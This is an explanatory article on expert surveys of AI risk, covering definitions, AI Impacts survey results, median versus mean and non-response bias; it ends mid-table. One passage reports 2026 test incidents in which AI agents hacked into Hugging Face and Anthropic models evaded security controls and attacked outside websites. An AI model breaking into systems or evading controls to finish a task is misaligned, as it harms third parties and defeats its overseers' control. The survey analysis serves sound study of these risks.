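# Expert opinion on the risks of unregulated advanced AI

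## The questions experts are asked, and who counts as an expert

Expert opinion on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) comes from surveys, forecasts, open letters, interviews and public statements in which people with relevant knowledge judge how likely AI is to do serious harm. The systems they consider are general-purpose models, which write text and software, and agents, which are programs that use these models to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier AI companies. People have argued for decades about machines outgrowing human control, but large surveys on the subject are more recent. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known series, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

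Experts mostly speak about two harms, mass unemployment and catastrophe, which have little in common. Unemployment would follow if AI worked as its makers intend and employers bought it to replace workers. Catastrophe would follow if people used AI as a weapon, or if a system pursued a goal and nobody could stop it. An expert can think one is likely and the other unlikely. Rules that reduce one risk may also do nothing about the other. For example, testing a model for safety before its release may help prevent a catastrophe but does not protect a clerk's job.

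### Definitions

Mass unemployment has no standard definition. A usable forecast of it needs a measure (such as the unemployment rate or the number of jobs in an occupation), the size of the change, and a date. A warning that lacks any of these is hard to prove wrong.

AI researchers have more often answered a related question about what machines will be able to do. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered questions about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation, yet respondents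 dated FAOL decades later than HLMI. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than by a difference in belief.

Neither term describes unemployment. The instructions for HLMI included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption" and excluded work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. A machine that could do a nurse's job more cheaply would not put nurses out of work until hospitals bought it, regulators allowed it and patients accepted it. New kinds of work may also appear in the meantime. Forecasting employment therefore requires more than a date for HLMI, and most of the other information comes from economists.

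Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and each study sets its own threshold, such as more than one million deaths. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. An AI-designed epidemic that killed two million people would pass that catastrophic threshold but would not be existential. If machines permanently took all important decisions out of human hands, that would be existential even if nobody died. Existential outcomes are rarer, so a person's estimate of existential risk should be lower than their estimate of catastrophic risk. People often mistakenly compare the two figures as if they measured the same thing.

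A question about "AI risk" may also cover human misuse, loss of control, or both. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent voice on AI safety, said in an interview for Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* that an AI system beyond human control might spread new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war. He stressed that this fear does not concern current systems and that he thought human misuse was the greater danger for the next year or two.

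AI Impacts gave respondents different versions of its question about existential risk. Some gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others gave a probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Another version added a limit of 100 years, while the others had no time limit. In a separate question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divide 100 per cent among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because of that assumption, someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can give "extremely bad" a high probability and still give a low one when asked about extinction without the assumption. Extinction is also only an example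 of "extremely bad", so the category is wider than existential risk.

### What "unregulated" can mean

None of the extinction questions told respondents what to assume about government action. Surveys of AI risk usually leave this out, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know the danger of *unregulated* AI, because "unregulated" can mean at least three things.

In the strictest sense, "unregulated" means that no binding law deals specifically with advanced AI. Ordinary law still applies in that case. China has no dedicated national AI law, but Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) describes September 2026 guidance in which the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply the existing Civil Code to AI disputes, with fault as the normal basis of liability. Someone injured by an AI system may have a claim against its maker. But ordinary liability takes effect after the damage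 is done, so it is of little use against a harm so severe that no courts remain.

On a looser reading, companies make only voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. In China, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a pact on AI agents in November, promising risk assessment, monitoring and an emergency cut-off, according to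 Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). Such promises may change what companies do, but they carry no penalty for a company that breaks them.

The third reading is business as usual, meaning that present laws and promises continue and develop roughly as expected. Many respondents probably assume this when a question doesn't mention regulation, but the baseline changes over time. When AI Impacts ran its survey in October 2023, no part of the European Union's AI Act yet applied. Some strict rules on AI also have no bearing on extinction. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

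When a survey question doesn't specify whether AI will be regulated, experts with very different views can give the same answer. For example, a hypothetical researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent without binding rules and 2 per cent with them, and thinks the two futures equally likely, so she answers 11 per cent. A colleague who thinks rules make no difference also answers 11 per cent. The results show them agreeing, although only she expects regulation to reduce the risk and so has a reason to want it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the same people about separate policy scenarios. A Delphi study (a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which experts see each other's reasoning and may revise their answers) is well suited to this. Without such scenarios, respondents estimate the risk under whatever policy they each happen to expect.

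In early December 2026 the law on advanced AI varies widely between jurisdictions. The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release, but it gives officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). State laws are binding, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes that those of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will probably remain the baseline for companies. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). When they take over in January 2027, they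 will lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and they have not agreed on a bill. The EU has gone furthest. Makers of general-purpose models have had legal duties there since August 2025, but duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will not apply until December 2027 or later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In China a planning official promised on 3 November to speed up comprehensive legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Interim rules of 2023 already require providers there to submit services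 that could sway public opinion for evaluation and registration. The register held 1,245 generative AI services at the latest count, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

Much recent testimony responds to events in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In the best-known case, some 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how far its agents would go to complete a task, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. Anthropic also reported that its models had evaded security controls and attacked third-party websites, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks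 in August. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and by November the European Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The incidents are good evidence that a developer can lose control of a system during a test, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a million deaths, let alone extinction. The date of an expert's opinion matters because nobody surveyed in 2023 could have taken these incidents into account.

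### Who counts as an expert

The largest surveys define an expert as someone who has published. AI Impacts identified people who published in 2022 at six leading machine learning and AI venues, and emailed the 20,066 whose addresses it could find. These researchers know what present methods can do and where they fail. But many work on narrow technical problems and may never have thought hard about extinction before the survey, and their training doesn't cover labour markets or the behaviour of governments. A low response rate would also leave room for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ in their views from those who don't.

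Staff of frontier AI companies can know things that published authors cannot, such as how an unreleased model behaves and what went wrong in recent tests. They also have a conflict of interest that could sway what they say. Most have a salary and perhaps shares at stake, which would seem to discourage alarm, although someone who builds a career on making AI safe has some incentive to believe the danger is real.

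That second motive applies more strongly to safety specialists, the researchers in companies, universities and non-profit groups who study how AI systems might escape control or be used as weapons. They know the arguments and experiments best. But people who think the danger is imaginary seldom make a career of studying it, so the group would lean towards worry even if its members had learned nothing since they joined. Their high estimates may reflect knowledge, selection or both, and readers cannot tell from the estimates alone how much each contributes.

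Economists are the natural authorities on unemployment because they study how quickly firms adopt a technology, what happens to wages, and where displaced workers go. Most are not authorities on what AI will be able to do in five years, so an economist's forecast can be wrong because it relies on an engineer's forecast that was wrong.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that have been resolved. They need no background in AI, but they are practised in weighing evidence and in distinguishing a 3 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance. It is uncertain whether this skill carries over to forecasting human extinction, because their records come from questions with known answers. Nobody has a record on extinction, and a correct prediction that it would happen could never be scored.

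Executives of frontier AI companies see the budgets, plans and unreleased systems, and they decide how fast to go. They are the best source on their own companies' intentions, but they also have products to sell. That interest can lead them to play down the danger to keep regulators away, or to play it up to make their products look powerful or to invite regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves, for instance by burdening smaller rivals.

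The probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI depends on how capable the systems become, whether control over them fails, whether anyone contains the damage and how governments respond. Each group of experts has real expertise in one or two of these at most. Civil engineers are in a far better position to judge the safety of a bridge, because they have seen many bridges stand and some fall.

### Median and mean

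Experts surveyed give a range of answers, which reports usually reduce to one number. Suppose ten experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, because the two middle answers are both 5. The mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by ten, is 16.3 per cent.

Both numbers are correct. The mean is more than three times the median because the two highest answers contribute 120 of the 163 points. Seven of the ten experts gave a figure below the mean. If the most worried expert had answered 100 instead of 70, the mean would rise to 19.3 and the median would stay at 5. If that expert had not responded, the mean of the other nine answers would be about 10.3 and the median would still be 5. The example is invented, but the gap between mean and median is realistic, since the broadest extinction question in the AI Impacts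 survey produced a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

The median is the right figure for what a typical expert thinks, because a handful of extreme answers, or of respondents who misread the question, cannot move it far. The mean is useful to a government that has no idea which of the ten experts to believe and so gives each the same weight. Such a government should plan on a risk of 16.3 per cent, because a one-in-ten chance that the most alarmed expert is right matters a great deal when the harm is this large. However, a few careless or insincere answers can move the mean a long way. To show how common serious worry is among experts, a report should give a share instead of the median or mean, such as the four in ten here who put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

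## Surveys of published AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They got 170 replies. On average the respondents put the chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This figure includes outcomes much milder than extinction, though people still quote it as an estimate of extinction. Two of the four groups had also already shown an interest in the subject by attending a conference on it.

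### Whom AI Impacts invited

AI Impacts avoided that problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at particular venues, whatever they worked on. Its 2016 survey got answers from 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and its 2022 survey got 738 from the same two. In 2023 it added four more venues, which is the main reason the sample grew to 2,778. Adding them doesn't seem to have changed the results much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys, found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

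AI Impacts began its latest survey in December 2024 by emailing 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the analysts removed those invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The results did not come out until September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which appears to conflict with the 2,778 respondents of the year before.

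AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical from one survey to the next but assigns many of them to respondents at random. One researcher may estimate the risk of extinction with no time limit, while another estimates the risk within the next 100 years. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the wording. Random assignment also keeps the questionnaire short. In 2023, each respondent estimated dates for only four of the survey's 39 tasks.

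Most results come from only a fraction of the full sample. The best-known extinction figure from 2023, a median of 5 per cent, comes from 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents. However, AI Impacts points out in its methods *FAQ* that everyone who finished the questionnaire answered two different questions about extinction or a similar outcome.

### The extinction questions

The three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit. Each respondent got one of these, and all respondents also got the question about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The table gives the 2023 answers reported by Grace and colleagues.

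| Cause or outcome named in the question | Time limit | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming HLMI exists | None ("in the long run") | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

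The range of 38 to 51 per cent that often appears in summaries of the survey covers all four rows. The lowest figure comes from the question in which respondents divided their probability among five outcomes, from very good to very bad. The mean answer to that question was 9 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the general question in the top row. Respondents may have given the worst outcome less probability because they also had to allow for good and neutral ones.

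The median probability of extinction from loss of control of an AI system was 10 per cent, while the median for extinction from AI advances in general was 5. The first probability can't be higher than the second, because loss of control is only one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. The difference in opinion is also smaller than the gap between the medians makes it look. Most people give round numbers when they estimate a probability of this kind, usually 5 or 10 in this range, so the median can double from 5 to 10 when the share of people answering 10 or more rises from 47 to 51 per cent.

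Most of the researchers who saw a serious chance of disaster were not pessimists overall. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Almost two-thirds of all respondents put some probability on both extremes. Senior researchers gave much the same answers as junior ones.

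Audiences who choose to hear about AI risk give very different figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how attendees at a public event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the general question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent and the median fell in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The adapted question specified that AI advances were "unimpeded", which brings it closer to asking about unregulated AI than any question in the AI Impacts series. That word may have raised the answers, but its effect cannot be isolated because the audience was self-selected, more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey, and attendees picked from bands instead of writing a number.

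### The latest answers

Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the median answer to the general extinction question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions of the question, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. SMARTmania's Czech-language *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and a mean of 18 per cent.

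Researchers' median estimate of extinction risk doubled in a year, which overstates the change in opinion for the reason just described. When the three shares from 2023 are pooled in the same way, weighted by number of answers, about 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent that year, compared with 51 per cent a year later. This is a modest shift towards worry, though larger than chance alone would usually produce in random samples of this size. The mean rose by only two points.

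The median probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 medians for the five outcomes, from best to worst, as 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. These add up to 80 rather than 100 because each median was taken separately. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. ChatGPT became famous during that year, and well-known researchers signed open letters about extinction, but these answers don't show that the publicity made AI researchers in general more worried.

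Respondents to the newest AI Impacts survey answered in December 2024, 21 months before publication and before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Those events may have changed some researchers' views, but the series can't show this until there is another survey.

### When researchers expect high-level machine intelligence

Researchers' views on timing have changed much more. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives HLMI a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, next to the median answer to the general extinction question.

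| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Median probability of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked (5% for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

In 2016 the expected date was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. Most of that change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The date had hardly changed in the previous six years, so each year brought it about a year closer. The same respondents expected full automation of labour much later, in 2098 according to the latest survey.

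Each of these dates is the year in which the average of all respondents' forecasts reaches 50 per cent, not the middle respondent's own answer. AI Impacts collects three pairs of year and probability from each person. A researcher might say, for instance, that HLMI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 8 years, a 50 per cent chance within 25 and a 90 per cent chance within 60. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every future year, and then average the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10 per cent in 2027.

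The literature gives two dates, 2059 and 2060, for the same forecast from the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues report the forecast as 37 years, which gives 2059 when counted from 2022, and Portfolio prints that date. Elsewhere in the same paper they give 2060, and they use that date when they say the forecast had moved 13 years closer by 2023, from 2060 to 2047. They don't explain the discrepancy, which is probably due to rounding. Respondents answered between June and August, so a forecast of roughly 37 and a half years would run to about the turn of 2060.

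A year's difference matters little compared with the choice of method. AI Impacts' reanalysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* judges that taking the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean changes the combined forecast a lot, while using more flexible curves changes it very little. It recommends the median, but with very low confidence that this is an improvement. "2042" is therefore best read as a rough summary of widely scattered opinions. The change from one survey to the next is more informative than any single date, as long as the analysts use the same method each time.

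Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when they estimated HLMI dates, but not when they answered the extinction questions. Some may have counted a law or treaty that halted the training of large models as such a disruption. If so, they estimated HLMI dates as if there would be no such law or treaty, but could allow for one in their extinction estimates.

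Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts for HLMI more than a decade earlier but assigned a lower probability to an extremely bad outcome. Expecting HLMI sooner therefore doesn't necessarily mean being more worried about it.

### Pace of progress and safety research

AI Impacts has not asked researchers whether they want binding rules. In its closest question, it asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future". In the latest survey, 34 per cent chose faster progress, 29 per cent the current speed and 34 per cent slower progress, according to Portfolio. In 2023 the figures were 39, 27 and 35 per cent. The share wanting "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 per cent between the two surveys.

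Respondents were asked to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", which rules out the common objection that a rival company or country would get ahead during a slowdown. About half the respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, yet only a third preferred slower progress, and the rest would feel best about the current speed or a faster one. Some may think that people would die waiting for better medicine, and others may doubt that going slower would make AI safer, but the published answers don't distinguish these reasons.

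Support for safety research is much broader. In the latest survey, 72 per cent wanted society to give it more or much more priority than it has now, compared with 70 per cent in 2023, 68 per cent in 2022 and a little under half in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also reports a share of 68 per cent, from a separate survey that Zhang and colleagues conducted in 2019. If the results are comparable, most of the rise happened by 2019, years before ChatGPT, and recent events have added little to it.

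This majority is less striking than it sounds because "AI safety" is a broad term. AI Impacts defined it as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who worries about medical software that misreads scans would support research under either definition. More research is also easy for researchers to support, since it requires nothing from governments or companies except money, some of which might go to the respondent's own field.

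AI Impacts also asked researchers about Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", because a highly capable system might carry out its instructions in a way its makers never intended. In 2023, 54 per cent of those asked considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

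In the same survey, 55 per cent of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns these were. Respondents may have been thinking of the general public and robot films rather than colleagues who had thought about the matter, so this answer is compatible with their own 10 per cent estimate.

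### What researchers worry about most

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In the latest survey, 83 per cent thought that AI-assisted false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 77 per cent thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was between 69 and 72 per cent for dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, for authoritarian control over populations, and for growing inequality. It was 46 and 43 per cent for two scenarios in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals. The ranking in 2023 was much the same. Near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless also ranked low in that survey, coming ninth when Grace and colleagues ordered the eleven scenarios by strength of concern.

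"Concern" combines how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, and the answers don't show how much each contributed. Deepfakes were already common when respondents filled in the questionnaire, so nobody had to guess whether the problem would arise. The question also covered only the next thirty years, so a researcher who expects HLMI in 2070 might give a 10 per cent chance of extinction with no time limit and still see little reason to worry about it before the 2050s. More than four in ten researchers reported substantial or extreme concern about an AI with the wrong goals. That is a high figure, and it ranks low here only because even more respondents were worried about the other scenarios.

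The contrast is much starker in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues. In response to an open-ended question, only about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. People who think that AI Impacts exaggerates the worry in the field, or that extinction is a fringe concern, can point to this result.

The two results can both be true, even of the same people. In a group of a hundred researchers, 51 could put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, while only three name extinction as their biggest worry about AI and the other 97 name misinformation, bias, surveillance or job losses. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent still thinks it 90 per cent likely not to happen, and most people name the trouble they expect to see. Similarly, most homeowners insure against fire,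 but few would name it as their biggest worry about their house.

Open questions also measure what comes to mind unprompted, whereas AI Impacts' respondents saw the word "extinction" in the question. People can answer a closed question with a number even if they have never thought about the subject, but an open question that allows only one answer misses their second-greatest fear. O'Donovan and colleagues' figure is better evidence of what researchers think about from day to day, while AI Impacts' figures better indicate whether they would dismiss the risk if asked.

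The 3 per cent figure still matters, because far more researchers would probably rank extinction first if they fully believed it had a one-in-ten chance of happening and weighed it by how bad it would be. Either they don't weigh harms that way, or many of them are not very confident in their estimates.

### Other surveys

Other teams have asked similar questions and got results both above and below AI Impacts' figures, and Grace and colleagues list several. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave a median probability of 2 per cent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of HLMI. AI Impacts' figure was 5 per cent, from authors at the same two conferences and with nearly the same wording. Estimates of such small probabilities evidently vary by a few percentage points between similar surveys.

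In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 respondents, 36 per cent agreed and 64 per cent disagreed. "Plausible" has no agreed probability, so a respondent who puts the risk at 5 per cent could honestly answer either way. The threshold is also lower than extinction, so one might expect more people to agree with the statement than to give extinction a serious probability. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, surveyed 216 computer science professors and found that 72 per cent were somewhat or extremely optimistic about the eventual outcome of AI, while 17 per cent were pessimistic. In the AI Impacts answers, such optimism often goes together with a 5 or 10 per cent chance of disaster.

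In a newer survey, published in autumn 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This share is not directly comparable with the third of researchers who preferred slower progress in December 2024, because AI Impacts asked them which pace would make them most optimistic and did not offer stopping as an answer.

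## How representative the surveys are

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not respond. The table gives the response rates that Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts and Portfolio report, or rates calculated from their counts of invitations and replies.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 | 5% |
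| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | more than 4,000 | 4% |

Dividing 2,778 replies by 20,066 addresses gives just under 14 per cent. The 2023 response rate is slightly higher, probably because some of the emails bounced. The rate for December 2024 is less certain. Of the 2,052 replies, 472 (23 per cent) came from people invited by mistake. Some of those who didn't reply were presumably invited by mistake too, so the response rate among eligible researchers could be a little above or below 10 per cent.

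Low response rates are normal for surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 per cent, and the expected rate was about 10 per cent when more than 20,000 people were invited. AI Impacts' response rate was therefore about as good as could be expected, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be misleading. Medical journals are stricter. In the forum debate below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly pointed out that JAMA asks for a response rate above 60 per cent and the BMJ for one above 65 per cent.

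A large sample reduces chance error but not non-response bias. With 1,489 answers to the extinction questions in the latest AI Impacts survey, chance alone would rarely move a share of 51 per cent by more than two or three points, but non-response bias can be many times larger. Small samples are subject to both kinds of error. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026, and nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That poll has the advantage of coming after the summer's incidents, but its margin of error is about ten points in either direction, before any bias.

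### What AI Impacts did about non-response

Researchers who dismiss talk of extinction might well delete an email about it, so AI Impacts's 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, instead of letting people pass the survey on to like-minded colleagues. It also offered respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders.

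Recipients could still learn the subject by opening the survey, and about 15 per cent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the subject. Only 73 per cent finished in 2022, so this argument is much weaker for the earlier survey.

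For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to answer as the average invitee and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten invitees were women, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the results much. People with a first degree from an Asian university were 84 per cent as likely to answer as the average invitee. They gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would slightly raise the survey's estimates of these risks.

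Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, considers another check more decisive. In 2023 only 10.3 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as in the whole sample. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they feel strongly about it, so the 5 per cent median probably does not result from worried researchers being more likely to respond.

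That argument holds for the median but is weaker for the other figures. So many respondents answer exactly 5 per cent that the median can stay the same while other answers change. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities. If such people were also more likely to take part, the mean and the share giving at least 10 per cent would be somewhat too high. AI Impacts ran these checks on the 2023 survey, which had a response rate 1.5 times that of the next survey.

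### How far non-response could move the result

In the same forum debate, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested quantifying this worry. He reckoned that if researchers who give extinction at least a 10 per cent chance were three times as likely to answer as those who don't, an observed share of 40 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 20 per cent (the exact figure is 18).

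The same correction works for the 51 per cent in the latest survey. Let *p* be the true share of worried researchers among everyone invited, and let *r* be the response rate of the others, so that worried researchers respond at a rate of 3*r*. Worried respondents then make up 3*rp* of the invitation list and the others make up *r*(1 − *p*). The worried share of all respondents is

3*rp* / (3*rp* + *r*(1 − *p*)) = 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

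If experts who are worried about advanced AI are three times as likely to answer a survey as those who are not, 51 per cent of respondents could be worried when the true figure is about 26 per cent. With a response rate of about 10 per cent and a list of 1,000 people, about 53 of the 258 worried experts would answer, along with about 50 of the other 742. The result does not depend on the overall response rate. If *p* is the true share who are worried, the share among respondents is 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*), which equals 0.51 when *p* = 0.51 / 1.98, or about 0.26.

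The result depends heavily on the assumed ratio.

| How likely worried researchers are to answer, compared with others | Share of all those invited who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 61% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |
| Ten times as likely | 9% |

The worried share is lowest if every non-respondent would have answered below 10 per cent. It is then 51 per cent of the tenth who replied, or about 5 per cent of those invited. For this to be true, every worried researcher on the list must have answered, but only one in nineteen of the rest. If every non-respondent was worried, the share is 95 per cent. Without some assumption about non-respondents, the survey shows only that the true share is between 5 and 95 per cent. Whatever the non-respondents think, about 760 published researchers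 gave a probability of 10 per cent or more.

Christiano, who introduced the threefold ratio, argued that it was too high. The invitation mentioned only progress in AI, and he saw no obvious reason why people's views on risk would make them three times as likely to respond. The largest differences in response rate that AI Impacts had found between groups, such as academics and industry staff or junior and senior authors, were about 1.5 to 1. He thought the effect of views on risk would be no larger than that, which would put the true figure for the latest survey between about 41 and 61 per cent.

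This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how much opinion affects the decision to answer. It is easy to look up the job and seniority of someone who did not reply, but not their opinion about extinction. lilly proposed inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person more, say $100, to get a much higher response rate. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the rate. In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, she accepts that paying some respondents much more than $50 would help measure the bias. Until someone does so, the best estimate of the share of invited researchers who see at least a one-in-ten chance is about half, and a sensible cautious figure is about a quarter.

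O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of AI researchers name existential risk as their main concern, but this finding needs at least as much caution, since 96 per cent of the people they contacted did not reply. AI Impacts criticises them for not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias and for excluding about 20 per cent of completed surveys. The first criticism is more serious, given that AI Impacts itself discarded a similar proportion of replies in its latest survey.

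### The effect of wording

Wording can also make a survey misrepresent its respondents' beliefs, even if everyone answers. The clearest case is the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL). The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent probability for each.

| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
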